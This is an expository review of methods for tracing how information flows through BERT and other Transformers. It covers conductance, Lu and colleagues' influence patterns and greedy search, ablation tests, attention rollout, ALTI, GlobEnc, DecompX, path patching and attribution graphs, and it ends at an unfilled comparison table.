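Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the conductances in any hidden layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the total change in the output. In the small network, each layer's conductances add up to 11. Conductance can rank the nodes within a layer, but its layer totals can't show which layer does the most computation, because a layer that only copies its input has the same total as one that does all the computing.

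Conductance has worked well for judging single components. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested it on the filters of an image-recognition network, which are groups of units that detect the same feature in different parts of an image. Among the ten highest-ranked filters for each image, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in the predicted label's score when they removed a filter, compared with 0.49 for internal influence. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after 3.7 filters on average. These tests support conductance as a measure of importance, but they don't show whether important filters in different layers lie on the same path.

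### When layer scores find the right path

Scoring the layers separately is guaranteed to find the strongest path if no path has a negative influence and one path carries more than half the total. Every node on that path then has more than half of its layer's total score, so no other node in its layer can outrank it. In the altered version of the small network, for example, the path through $a_1$ and $b_1$ carried 6 of 11. The guarantee doesn't hold with negative influences, because other paths can cancel part of a node's score.

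Layer scores also lose no information if the influence through every $a$ node divides among the $b$ nodes in the same proportions. Each path's influence is then the product of its two node scores divided by the total influence. In the original network, this rule would give the path through $a_1$ and $b_1$ an influence of $7 \times 6 / 11 \approx 3.8$ instead of the actual 2.

Du and colleagues measure how concentrated the influence is by calculating an entropy over the paths:

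$$H = -\sum_p q_p \log_2 q_p, \qquad q_p = \frac{|I(p)|}{\sum_{p'} |I(p')|}$$

The entropy is zero if one path carries everything and highest if all paths carry equal amounts. The small network has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four paths. As with backpropagation, an algorithm can compute the entropy without listing the paths.

Du and colleagues expected harder tasks to spread influence over more paths. They trained two-layer Transformers on artificial tasks, such as checking whether a sequence contained certain numbers, but the results didn't support this expectation, so a task's difficulty doesn't reliably predict whether one path dominates. For BERT, Lu and colleagues found that the nodes with the highest conductance in each layer preserved much of the model's accuracy, but less than the nodes they found by tracing paths.

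## What did tracing paths through BERT find?

Lu and colleagues found that BERT can answer nearly all test sentences correctly with only a small set of selected paths left in place. About three quarters of the steps on those paths use skip connections, though this figure doesn't measure how much each step contributes. The selected paths may not explain what the complete model does, because the search favours paths that push towards the correct answer.

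The work appeared in November 2020 as *Abstracting Influence Paths for Explaining (Contextualization of) BERT Models*, which used the term "multi-partite patterns". The final version, from December 2021, uses "influence patterns".

### What is an influence pattern?

An influence pattern is an ordered list of nodes that stands for all the paths passing through those nodes in that order. In the farmer sentence, the shortest pattern lists only "farmer" at layer 0 and the model's output, so it covers every path between them. Adding the hidden state of "that" at layer 3 narrows the pattern to paths through that hidden state.

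The output in question, $t$, is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. Here that is the score of "is" minus the score of "are", so a positive influence pushes the prediction towards "is". For a pattern $\pi = (n_0, n_1, \dots, n_k)$ that starts at the word $n_0 = s$ and ends at $n_k = t$, the influence is

$$I(\pi) = \text{E}_z\!\left[\sum_{p \,\supseteq\, \pi}\;\prod_{(u,v)\in p}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\right] = \text{E}_z\!\left[\frac{\partial n_1}{\partial n_0}\cdot\frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}\cdots\frac{\partial n_k}{\partial n_{k-1}}\right]$$

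The sum runs over all paths $p$ that contain the listed nodes, and $\text{E}_z$ is the average over a chosen set of inputs $z$. The two forms are equal because the derivative between two listed nodes already adds up every path between them. As in conductance, multiplying the result by the change in the word's input vector gives a single number.

A pattern can be as general as a node score or as specific as a single path. A pattern with only one node between the word and the output gives that word's share of the node's conductance, provided the average uses the same inputs. A pattern that lists one hidden state at every layer gives the influence of a single path through them.

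### Two graphs of the same model

Lu and colleagues trace patterns in two graphs of BERT. One contains only the hidden states. A pattern in this graph might show that influence from "farmer" stays at position three up to layer 3, then moves to the mask at layer 4, but it doesn't show which component moved it.

The other graph adds a node for each attention head and each skip connection between neighbouring layers. A step from position three to position eight has to use an attention head, but a step that stays at position three can use either the skip connection or a head, since a position can also attend to itself.

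BERT-base has too many paths to check one by one, so Lu and colleagues use a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each layer and never revisits it:

1. Start with a pattern that contains only the input word and the output.
2. Add each hidden state at the next layer in turn, compute the influence of the resulting pattern, and keep the hidden state that gives the highest value.
3. Repeat this for the following layers, always counting only the paths that pass through the nodes already chosen.
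4. For each step between two chosen hidden states, pick the attention head or skip connection with the highest influence.

For the hidden states of the farmer sentence in BERT-base, this search needs 121 influence scores, eleven for each of the eleven layers between the word and the final mask state. The search takes earlier choices into account, unlike a separate ranking of each layer, so it would find the strongest path in the small network from the previous section.

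### How the greedy search can fail

The search can still miss the strongest path, because it chooses each node by the total influence of all the paths through it. Suppose the paths through two layers have these influences:

| | Through $b_1$ | Through $b_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $a_1$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Through $a_2$ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The search picks $a_1$ because 6 is more than 5. Both paths through $a_1$ carry 3, so the search ends with one of them and never evaluates the path through $a_2$ and $b_1$, which carries 5.

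A search backwards from the output would succeed here, picking $b_1$, which has a total of 8, and then $a_2$. Searching in both directions and keeping the better result would be an improvement that takes little extra computation, although both searches fail on some other tables.

The greedy search is most likely to miss the best path when a node's influence is divided among many moderate paths. As with separate layer rankings, if no influences are negative, the search always finds a path that carries more than half the total, if one exists. In the six-layer model that Lu and colleagues used for some tests, an eleven-token sentence has only $11^5 = 161{,}051$ routes through the hidden states. Checking all of them by computer for a sample of sentences would show how often the greedy search finds the best one.

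### Could an exact search do better?

For single numbers, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) developed an efficient exact search in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. Their search is for networks that process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. They measure a path's relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, dividing it among the components of each layer. Like path influence, a path's relevance is a product of one factor per step.

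Their search also works backwards, but stores the strongest single continuation from each node instead of the total of all continuations. In the table above, the strongest continuation from $a_1$ carries 3 and the strongest from $a_2$ carries 5, so the search correctly starts with $a_2$. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of paths grows exponentially.

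Negative factors complicate this because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the continuation that looks worst can become the best after one more negative step. Xiong and colleagues therefore search for the path with the largest absolute value. If that path is negative, they group the remaining paths by the layer where they first depart from it, search each group, and repeat until they have enough positive paths. With suitable settings, more than half of the strongest paths were positive.

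The exact method doesn't carry over directly to BERT's hidden states, for two reasons. The first is that a hidden state has hundreds of entries, so the best way to continue a path from it can depend on the values the path arrives with. Suppose a hidden state has just two entries. The next step through $b_1$ multiplies them by 5 and 1 and adds the results, while the step through $b_2$ multiplies them by 2 and 4 and adds the results. A path that arrives with $(1, 0)$ should continue through $b_1$, which gives 5 instead of 2, but a path that arrives with $(0, 1)$ should continue through $b_2$, which gives 4 instead of 1. No single continuation is best for both paths, so a search cannot store just one.

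Searching for paths between single entries avoids this problem, but the strongest such path may not pass through the hidden state that carries the most in total. Suppose the strongest single-entry path carries 4 and passes through one word, while three paths that each carry 2 pass through different entries of another word's hidden state. This search would select the first word, even though the second word's hidden state carries 6 in total. Xiong and colleagues describe the same mismatch and use an approximate search for whole vectors. This approximate search was accurate in their tests on molecules, epidemics and language data, but those tests used graph networks.

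The other obstacle is that Lu and colleagues define a path's influence as an average over inputs. Suppose a path has two steps, with derivatives 2 and 0 on one input and 0 and 2 on another. The derivatives multiply to zero on both inputs, so the path's average influence is zero. A search that averaged each step separately would get 1 for both steps and give the path an influence of 1. An exact search could find the strongest path for each input, but those paths might differ from the one with the highest average.

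### Testing the patterns by removing everything else

Lu and colleagues tested their patterns on three kinds of task. Two of them used a six-layer BERT:

- **Subject-verb agreement**, as in the choice between "is" and "are" in the farmer sentence.
- **Reflexive pronouns**, in which the model has to match a form such as "himself", "herself" or "themselves" to an earlier noun. Separate tests cover number and gender.

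The third task was sentiment analysis, in which BERT-base labels a sentence as positive or negative.

They then set every node outside the selected patterns to zero and counted how often the remaining model gave the correct answer. For comparison, they did the same with random patterns and with the nodes ranked highest by other methods, including conductance, internal influence and attention weights. The table compares their patterns with conductance, the strongest of the methods for which a direct comparison is most informative.

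| What remains in the model | Lowest accuracy on any task | Highest accuracy on any task | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence patterns | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Nodes with the highest conductance | 71% | 95% | 89% |

Lu and colleagues summarise the results as a 25% gain over layer-based methods. Against conductance alone, the gain is 9 percentage points, or about 10%. In an appendix, they describe this gap as small and expected. That is plausible, since both methods use the same kind of derivatives and differ only in whether they consider the nodes together or one layer at a time. The 25% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much tracing paths adds to the best layer-based method.

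The gap between the patterns and conductance also varies widely by task, which the mean doesn't show. The patterns scored at least 25 points higher where conductance scored 71%, but could have scored at most 5 points higher where it scored 95%. Choosing nodes separately seems to work well for some tasks and badly for others, as one would expect if the strongest nodes lie on the same path only some of the time.

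The comparison with attention weights is harder to interpret. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a route supports "is" or "are". The patterns can show this because they use derivatives of the difference between the correct and wrong answers' scores. Their advantage over attention may come partly from including this information, as well as from following connected paths.

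### More accurate than the complete model

The complete model was right 73% of the time on gender agreement, but keeping only the selected patterns raised its accuracy to 99%.

This happens because the search looks for paths that push towards the correct answer. Suppose three paths contribute +2, −4 and +1 to the difference between "himself" and "herself", where "himself" is correct. The total is −1, so the complete model wrongly predicts "herself". If the ablation keeps only the +2 path, it removes the −4 path that caused the mistake, and the model correctly predicts "himself".

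The reduced model gets 99% of the gender sentences right and the complete model gets 73%, so on at least 26% of the sentences the reduced model is right and the complete model is wrong. An explanation of BERT's behaviour should account for those mistakes, but the reduced model corrects them.

High accuracy after ablation still shows that the selected components contain enough information to choose the correct form, and that this information can reach the output through them. A better test of whether they explain the complete model would count how often the ablated and complete models agree, including on sentences that the complete model gets wrong. It could also select patterns that push towards whichever answer the complete model gives.

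Each input word also has its own pattern, and where the retained components connect, the reduced model may use routes that the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured a similar effect in Pythia. The effect could be smaller in BERT, but we cannot separate it from the contribution of the patterns themselves using accuracy alone.

### What the skip-connection figure counts

When Lu and colleagues traced patterns through the graph that includes attention heads, 75.4% of the nodes chosen between hidden states were skip connections. They conclude that a significant portion of the information in BERT flows through skip connections instead of attention heads.

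Some of this result follows from the structure of the model. A path through six layers takes six steps. If influence from "farmer" moves to the mask only once, one step must use an attention head, but the other five, or 83%, can use skip connections. With two moves between words, the share would be at most 67%. In a twelve-layer model, a single move would allow 92%. We would therefore expect a high percentage if influence changes position only a few times, however much attention matters when it does.

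The count also depends on how the search chooses each step. When a step stays at one position, the search compares the single skip connection with each attention head separately. Suppose the skip connection has an influence of 3 and each of BERT-base's twelve heads has an influence of 1. The search selects the skip connection because 3 is more than 1, so the count records one skip connection and no attention heads, even though the heads together carry 12 of the total influence of 15.

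The 75.4% is thus a share of the selected nodes, not of the total influence. A researcher could measure shares of the total influence by adding up the influence of all the heads at each step and comparing the sum with the influence of the skip connection. That sum could also mislead, because heads with opposite influences can cancel each other out.

The finding nevertheless exposes a gap in maps of attention weights. These maps can show that the mask attends to "farmer" at layer 4, but not how the word's information reached that layer. On the selected paths, skip connections usually carried it there. This agrees with Li and Subramani's comparison of attention outputs and full hidden states.

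### Routes through "that" and "not bad"

Lu and colleagues also use patterns to examine how particular words affect a prediction. Their examples include "that" in agreement sentences and "not bad" in sentiment analysis, whose effects are hard to judge from a single score.

In the farmer sentence, "that" refers back to "farmer", so it could pass the noun's number on to the verb. But "that" can also be a singular word in English, as in "that farmer", so it might lead BERT to choose "is" whatever the subject. The pattern for the first explanation starts at "farmer" and goes through the position of "that", while the pattern for the second starts at "that". A conductance score for the hidden state of "that" adds both patterns together.

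The difference matters most when the subject is plural. In "The farmers that the parent loves are tall", the word "that" would help BERT choose "are" if it passed on the subject's number, but would push BERT towards "is" if BERT treated it as singular. Comparing the patterns for singular and plural subjects could therefore show whether BERT relies on a misleading cue, and an experiment that altered or removed "that" could confirm it.

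The words in "not bad" mean something together that neither means alone. A list of word scores might give "bad" a negative influence and "not" a positive one without showing whether BERT combined them. If the pattern for "not" goes through the position of "bad" before it reaches the output, the two words probably interact there.

Even then, the pattern doesn't show what the interaction does. Influences along different paths add up, whereas negation changes the effect of another word. The influence of "bad" already depends on "not", since the derivatives are computed with both words in the input. Tracing "bad" again with "not" removed from the sentence would show whether its path changes, or whether its influence weakens or reverses sign.

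These examples illustrate what patterns can distinguish, but a few sentences cannot show how often BERT uses a given path. A pattern also does not identify the information that travels along the path. A strong path from "farmer" to the mask shows that changes in the word's vector affect the choice of verb through those nodes. But the vector contains the noun's meaning and other properties as well as its grammatical number. Showing which of them matters requires an experiment like the one in which Lasri and colleagues removed grammatical number.

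### Do consistent patterns mean better performance?

Lu and colleagues report that BERT performs better on tasks where the patterns are more consistent across sentences. If BERT uses a general rule for agreement, "farmer" and "teacher" should affect the verb by similar routes when they occupy the same place in similar sentences. If it relies on facts about individual words, the routes might vary more.

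However, the test sentences can also affect how consistent the patterns are. The search is more likely to select the same positions when sentences share a structure and length, while sentiment can depend on any word in a sentence. The search also adds some variation, because when two scores are nearly equal, a small change in either can lead to a different path. If near-ties are more common on difficult tasks, patterns would be less consistent there even if BERT processed the sentences in much the same way.

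Consistency may therefore be a sign of how reliably BERT performs a task, but it doesn't show that a shared route causes the better performance. To test that, researchers would need to disrupt the shared route and check whether accuracy falls most on the tasks with consistent patterns.

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) covers the pattern method, but as a survey it doesn't provide an independent test of the reported accuracies or of the link between consistency and performance.

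### What happens when most of BERT is zero?

Setting nearly all of a model's nodes to zero creates internal states that no sentence is likely to produce. The reduced model's accuracy may therefore reflect how BERT responds to zeros as well as the information the patterns carry.

For example, setting a hidden state to zero doesn't remove its position from the attention calculation. Suppose the mask gives "farmer" an attention score of 2 and itself a score of 0, and the other nine hidden states are zero. Leaving aside bias terms, each zero state gets a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If the model then recalculates its attention weights, "farmer" receives

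$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1 + 9} \approx 0.42$$

The nine empty positions receive about 52% of the weight and contribute nothing. If the ablation removed them from the calculation completely, "farmer" would receive 88%. The choice between two reasonable ways of removing the same words can thus change how strongly "farmer" affects the mask.

Layer normalisation can distort the result in the opposite direction, by enlarging a weak signal after the ablation has removed the other signals. Suppose an attention head adds a small vector $m$ to a much larger vector $x$ at the mask. In the complete model, $m$ changes the normalised sum only slightly. If the ablation sets $x$ to zero, normalisation enlarges $m$ to roughly the size the whole sum would have had. The reduced model could then choose the correct verb using a signal that had little effect in the complete model.

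Replacing nodes with their average values, or with values from another sentence, would keep the hidden states closer to those BERT normally processes. If the patterns still preserved the complete model's answers and did better than conductance under these replacements, there would be much stronger evidence that they describe BERT's usual routes.

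## Do other ways of tracing information through BERT agree?

Other methods support Lu and colleagues' finding that much of the information in BERT travels through skip connections. The best evidence comes from measuring vectors inside the attention sub-layers, where about four fifths of the output at an average position comes from that position's own input. However, some of the methods assume how much the skip connections contribute instead of measuring it. Most also identify which input words matter but don't show which route their information took.

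### Multiplying attention weights

Attention weights at layer 8 apply to the hidden states of layer 7, each of which already mixes information from several words. The weights of a single high layer therefore can't show how much each input word contributes. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to combine the weights of successive layers, attention rollout and attention flow.

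Both begin by correcting for skip connections. Let $W$ be a layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and $V$ its input vectors. Adding the input to the attention output gives roughly $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these corrected matrices. Take an invented two-layer model with only two tokens, "farmer" (first row and column) and the mask (second row and column). Each row shows where one token gets its information:

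$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.6 & 0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.10 & 0.90\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.90 & 0.10\\ 0.30 & 0.70\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.36 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

Rollout attributes 0.36 of the mask's final vector to "farmer". Of this, $0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.09$ stays at "farmer" in layer 1 and moves to the mask in layer 2, while $0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.27$ moves to the mask in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2. Without the correction for skip connections, the total would be 0.64.

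Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the two paths carry 0.10 and 0.30, for a total of 0.40. In larger networks, paths that share a pipe must split its capacity.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer Transformer they had trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the prediction changed. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also compared the methods with gradients in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a sentiment task. The correlations there were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

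Neither method can test the finding about skip connections, because both fix the skip connection's weight at one half in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions. Researchers still use rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, applies it to an image model with the same correction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout describes the spread of attention, not the exact changes in the hidden states.

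### Why the size of a vector matters

An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vector may be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the product:

$$\text{contribution of token } j \text{ to position } i = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the token's vector after the head's value and output matrices transform it. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8. A map of attention weights would rank the first token higher, even though the second contributes twice as much.

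This happens in BERT with the separator token, which receives very large attention weights in some layers. In 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's transformed vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the token contributed little. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones, although the weights hardly depended on word frequency.

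Another weakness of attention weights is that different sets of them can produce the same output, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. If one token's transformed vector is exactly the average of two others, taking 0.2 of the weight from that token and giving 0.1 to each of the others leaves the head's output unchanged. A BERT-base head produces vectors of 64 entries, and for texts longer than about 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights generally give the same output. When Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect, the separator's peak in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the finding about the separator's short vectors. A short input like the farmer sentence avoids this ambiguity, but its weights still don't reflect the vectors' lengths.

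### How much does each layer mix?

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measurement to the skip connection around attention and the normalisation that follows it. They split the result at each position into a part $c_i$ from all the other positions and a part $s_i$ from the position's own input, which arrives through the skip connection or through the position's attention to itself. The mixing ratio is

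$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert + \lVert s_i\rVert}$$

The split requires no approximation. Layer normalisation divides the whole sum by a single number, so each part can be divided by that number separately. The learned constant $\beta$ belongs to neither part and is left out.

The table shows how the average mixing ratio in BERT-base depends on what the calculation includes.

| What the calculation includes | Average mixing ratio |
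|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with half the total given to the skip connection | 48.6% |
| Attention weights, vector lengths and the actual skip connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

The position's own input therefore accounts for 81.2% on average. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to value and output matrices that tend to shrink the vectors, heads that put large weights on short vectors, and learned scaling in layer normalisation that further favours the skip connection. They found that the share from other positions was similarly low in 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starts, and was 15% in BERT-large.

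These results are good evidence for Lu and colleagues' conclusion because they come from a different kind of measurement. But the similarity between 81.2% and the 75.4% of nodes on the selected paths is partly a coincidence, because Kobayashi and colleagues compare vector lengths at all positions, while Lu and colleagues count steps on paths chosen for their influence on one answer.

A short vector can also have a large effect, because BERT needs very little information to choose between "is" and "are", and later layers may be highly sensitive to the direction that carries it. The average also hides differences between tokens, whose individual ratios ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. In the middle and later layers, ratios were higher for masked tokens (19% to 30%) than overall (15% to 20%). We would expect more mixing at the mask if BERT collects information there to fill in the missing word. The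 higher ratios also fit Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT comes to rely on the verb's position for grammatical number in the upper layers.

The difference between 48.6% and 18.8% compounds over layers. A rough calculation can assume that every layer of BERT-base has the average ratio and that the shares can be multiplied. The share that stays at its own position through all twelve layers would then be $0.514^{12}$, or 0.03%, under the half-and-half assumption, but $0.812^{12}$, or 8%, with the measured ratio. This leaves out information that moves to another position and comes back, as well as the feed-forward networks, which Kobayashi and colleagues didn't analyse.

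### Does a hidden state still represent its word?

Probes on single positions usually assume that the hidden state at "farmer" still represents "farmer" in the upper layers. To test this, Brunner and colleagues trained a function for each layer of BERT-base to predict a token's layer-0 vector from its hidden state. They counted a token as identifiable if the prediction was closer to the token's own layer-0 vector than to that of any other token in the same input. The test used 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each.

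They found that tokens largely keep their identity, but less so with depth, and not always in the later layers. Most of the information about a token's identity is in the direction of its hidden state, with little in its length.

This result, too, is about what can be decoded. The lookup only has to distinguish a word from the others in its input, which may require just a small part of the hidden state. Brunner and colleagues therefore also used derivatives to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state. A token's contribution to the hidden state at its own position fell steadily with depth, though it usually remained the largest. The rest came from many other tokens, mostly nearby.

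BERT can mix tokens only slightly in each layer and still mix them strongly over the whole model. In the rough calculation above, 8% of the final vector comes directly from the token's own position. If the other 92% were spread evenly over 57 tokens, each would contribute 1.6%, and the token itself would still be the largest contributor.

Brunner and colleagues criticise probing studies that don't consider how much of the original word a hidden state still represents. If a probe at "farmer" in layer 10 detects a singular noun, that information might come from "farmer" itself, or attention might have brought it in from the rest of the sentence. Maps that add up the attention to one position over several layers have the same problem, because the position may contain a different mixture of information in each layer. A test of token identity shows whether the word is still recognisable at that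 position, but not whether the detected property came from that word.

### Following contributions through whole layers

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) next tried to combine the measured contributions across layers. In *GlobEnc*, they included the second skip connection and second normalisation in each layer's measurement, then multiplied the resulting matrices as in rollout. They left out the feed-forward network's direct contribution because its activation function is non-linear.

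Modarressi and colleagues compared each method's scores for the input words with a gradient-based score on three text-classification tasks. GlobEnc's rank correlations were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.72. Ordinary rollout, which puts half the weight on the skip connection, had correlations of −0.24, −0.05 and 0.13. When they kept the attention weights but replaced the fixed half with the measured mixing ratio, the correlations rose to 0.19, 0.27 and 0.53. The skip connection's weight therefore matters a great deal.

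They also tested whether a single layer would be enough. On the sentiment task, contributions from layer 12 alone correlated at 0.41 with the gradient scores, compared with 0.77 after combining all the layers. This is evidence against layer-by-layer explanations that doesn't rely on influence patterns. It doesn't show that the scores are right, since a method that agreed perfectly with gradients would also share their errors.

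Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaced vector length with closeness to the output. In their method, ALTI, the contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1\right)}$$

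where $y_i$ is the output of the attention sub-layer, $T_{ij}$ is the part that comes from token $j$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. This sum is less sensitive than ordinary length to the few entries that are unusually large in BERT's vectors.

Suppose the output $(4, 1)$ is the sum of $(4, 3)$ from one token and $(0, -2)$ from another. The vectors have lengths 5 and 2, so a method based on length gives the second token 29% of the credit. ALTI gives the second token no credit because that token's vector is too far from the output. But the second token lowered the second entry from 3 to 1, so ALTI can miss a token whose vector partly cancels the others.

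Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by removing the words it ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of BERT's original prediction fell. A larger fall means the method found words that matter more.

| Method | Fall in probability, sentiment | Fall in probability, subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.251 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.223 | 0.317 |
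| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.372 |

Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, but Modarressi and colleagues found it essential. Including only the first normalisation lowered their correlation on the sentiment task from 0.73 to −0.21. They noticed that the two normalisations have unusually large weights whose opposite effects partly cancel. The second normalisation may matter less for ALTI because ALTI's measure is less sensitive to such weights.

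### Keeping the vectors separate

Rollout reduces each contribution to a single positive number before moving to the next layer. If a word contributes a vector to one position and the exact opposite vector to another, and a later layer adds the two together, they cancel, but rollout still counts both.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping a separate vector for each input token at every position:

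$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

Here $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the part of hidden state $i$ that comes from input token $k$. Each part passes through attention, the skip connections, normalisation, the feed-forward network and finally the classifier. Each token then has a positive or negative score for each possible answer, and the scores for an answer add up to the model's score for it.

DecompX has to approximate how much each token contributes to the output of the feed-forward network's activation function. It divides the function's output by its input and multiplies each token's contribution to the input by that ratio. For example, if two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, its input is 2 and GELU outputs about 1.95. The ratio is about 0.98, so the tokens' contributions to the output are about 2.93 and −0.98.

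These two numbers add up to the output, but other ways of dividing it would too. Without the first token, the unit would have an input of −1 and an output of about −0.16, so removing that token lowers the output by only 2.11. A DecompX score therefore gives a word's share of the result but doesn't predict what would happen if the word were missing.

Modarressi and colleagues nevertheless found that DecompX was much better at identifying the words BERT depends on. They replaced the highest-ranked words with mask tokens and measured how much the probability of the original prediction fell on average.

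| Method | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Question answering | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Much of the improvement came from including the final classifier. Removing it hurt the results more than removing the feed-forward networks did. Carrying vectors forward instead of single numbers also helped. Adding the feed-forward network to GlobEnc improved it only slightly, from 0.307 to 0.326 on sentiment.

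Like a node score, a DecompX score adds up all the routes from a word to the answer. DecompX treats the attention weights as fixed, so if "that" helps a head attend to "farmer" but adds little to the vectors itself, its score is low. Influence patterns can include this effect, because their derivatives also measure how a change in a word changes the attention weights.

### Single routes in generative models

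For models that generate text, researchers often test connections by changing them. In path patching, they run the model on two similar inputs and transfer values from one run to the other along a chosen route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used the method on GPT-2 small. To test the route from one attention head to a later component, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the original text and an altered version, and record the outputs of all the attention heads.
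2. Run the original text again, giving the chosen head its output from the altered text and holding all other heads at their original values. Record what the later component would now receive or compute.
3. Run the original text once more with only the later component changed to this recorded value, and measure the change in the answer.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through them, but the route may still pass through the feed-forward networks, which are not held fixed. In the farmer sentence, the altered text could replace "farmer" with "farmers". A shift towards "are" would then be direct evidence that number information travels along the route.

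*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, explains that the method extends to any number of paths. Path patching takes its replacement values from a real text, so it avoids the states full of zeros that make Lu and colleagues' ablations hard to interpret. However, it needs a suitable pair of texts for each question.

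Ferrando and Voita removed that requirement in *Information Flow Routes* (2024). Their method calculates how much each head contributes to the vector that the skip connections carry, then builds a graph of the important contributions for a single text. *The Same But Different* (2024) used both methods to compare how language models process different languages. It reports that flow routes tend to produce larger graphs with more general-purpose components. Such a graph is useful for finding candidate routes, which path patching can then test.

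### Attribution graphs and cross-layer transcoders

Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025. The nodes in these graphs are input tokens, possible outputs and "features". Each feature is a pattern that ideally corresponds to one recognisable property. The features come from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a feed-forward network while using only a few features at a time.

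Skip connections cause a problem for transcoders that cover one layer each. A feature for "plural subject" that appears at layer 3 may remain in the hidden states up to layer 8, and each transcoder may learn its own version of it. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, the graph then contains several nodes for what is really one computation. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to the feed-forward outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

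$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} D_{\ell \to \ell'}\, a_\ell$$

Here $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the imitated output at layer $\ell'$, $a_\ell$ lists how active the features of layer $\ell$ are, and $D_{\ell \to \ell'}$ is a learned matrix. The plural feature can then be a single node at layer 3 with effects up to layer 8.

The strength of an edge depends on what the first feature adds, how the model carries that forward, and how strongly the second feature responds. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) calculates these strengths with the attention weights and normalisation held fixed. It keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. Edges can be positive or negative, so the graph can show competing influences.

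Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended to "farmer". The paths run through a replacement model, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes, so they still need testing in the original model. Each edge also combines the skip connections and attention heads between two features, so its strength doesn't show how much each skip connection or head contributed.

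*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that process images and text, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no application to BERT or a similar encoder, though one may exist. BERT has the feed-forward networks that a transcoder imitates, so the approach should also work there in principle.

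The table compares all these methods with influence patterns. A dash marks details that *The Same But Different* doesn't give in its description of flow routes.

| Method | Attention | Skip connection | Feed-forward network | Positive and negative effects | Does it support a large role for skip connections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
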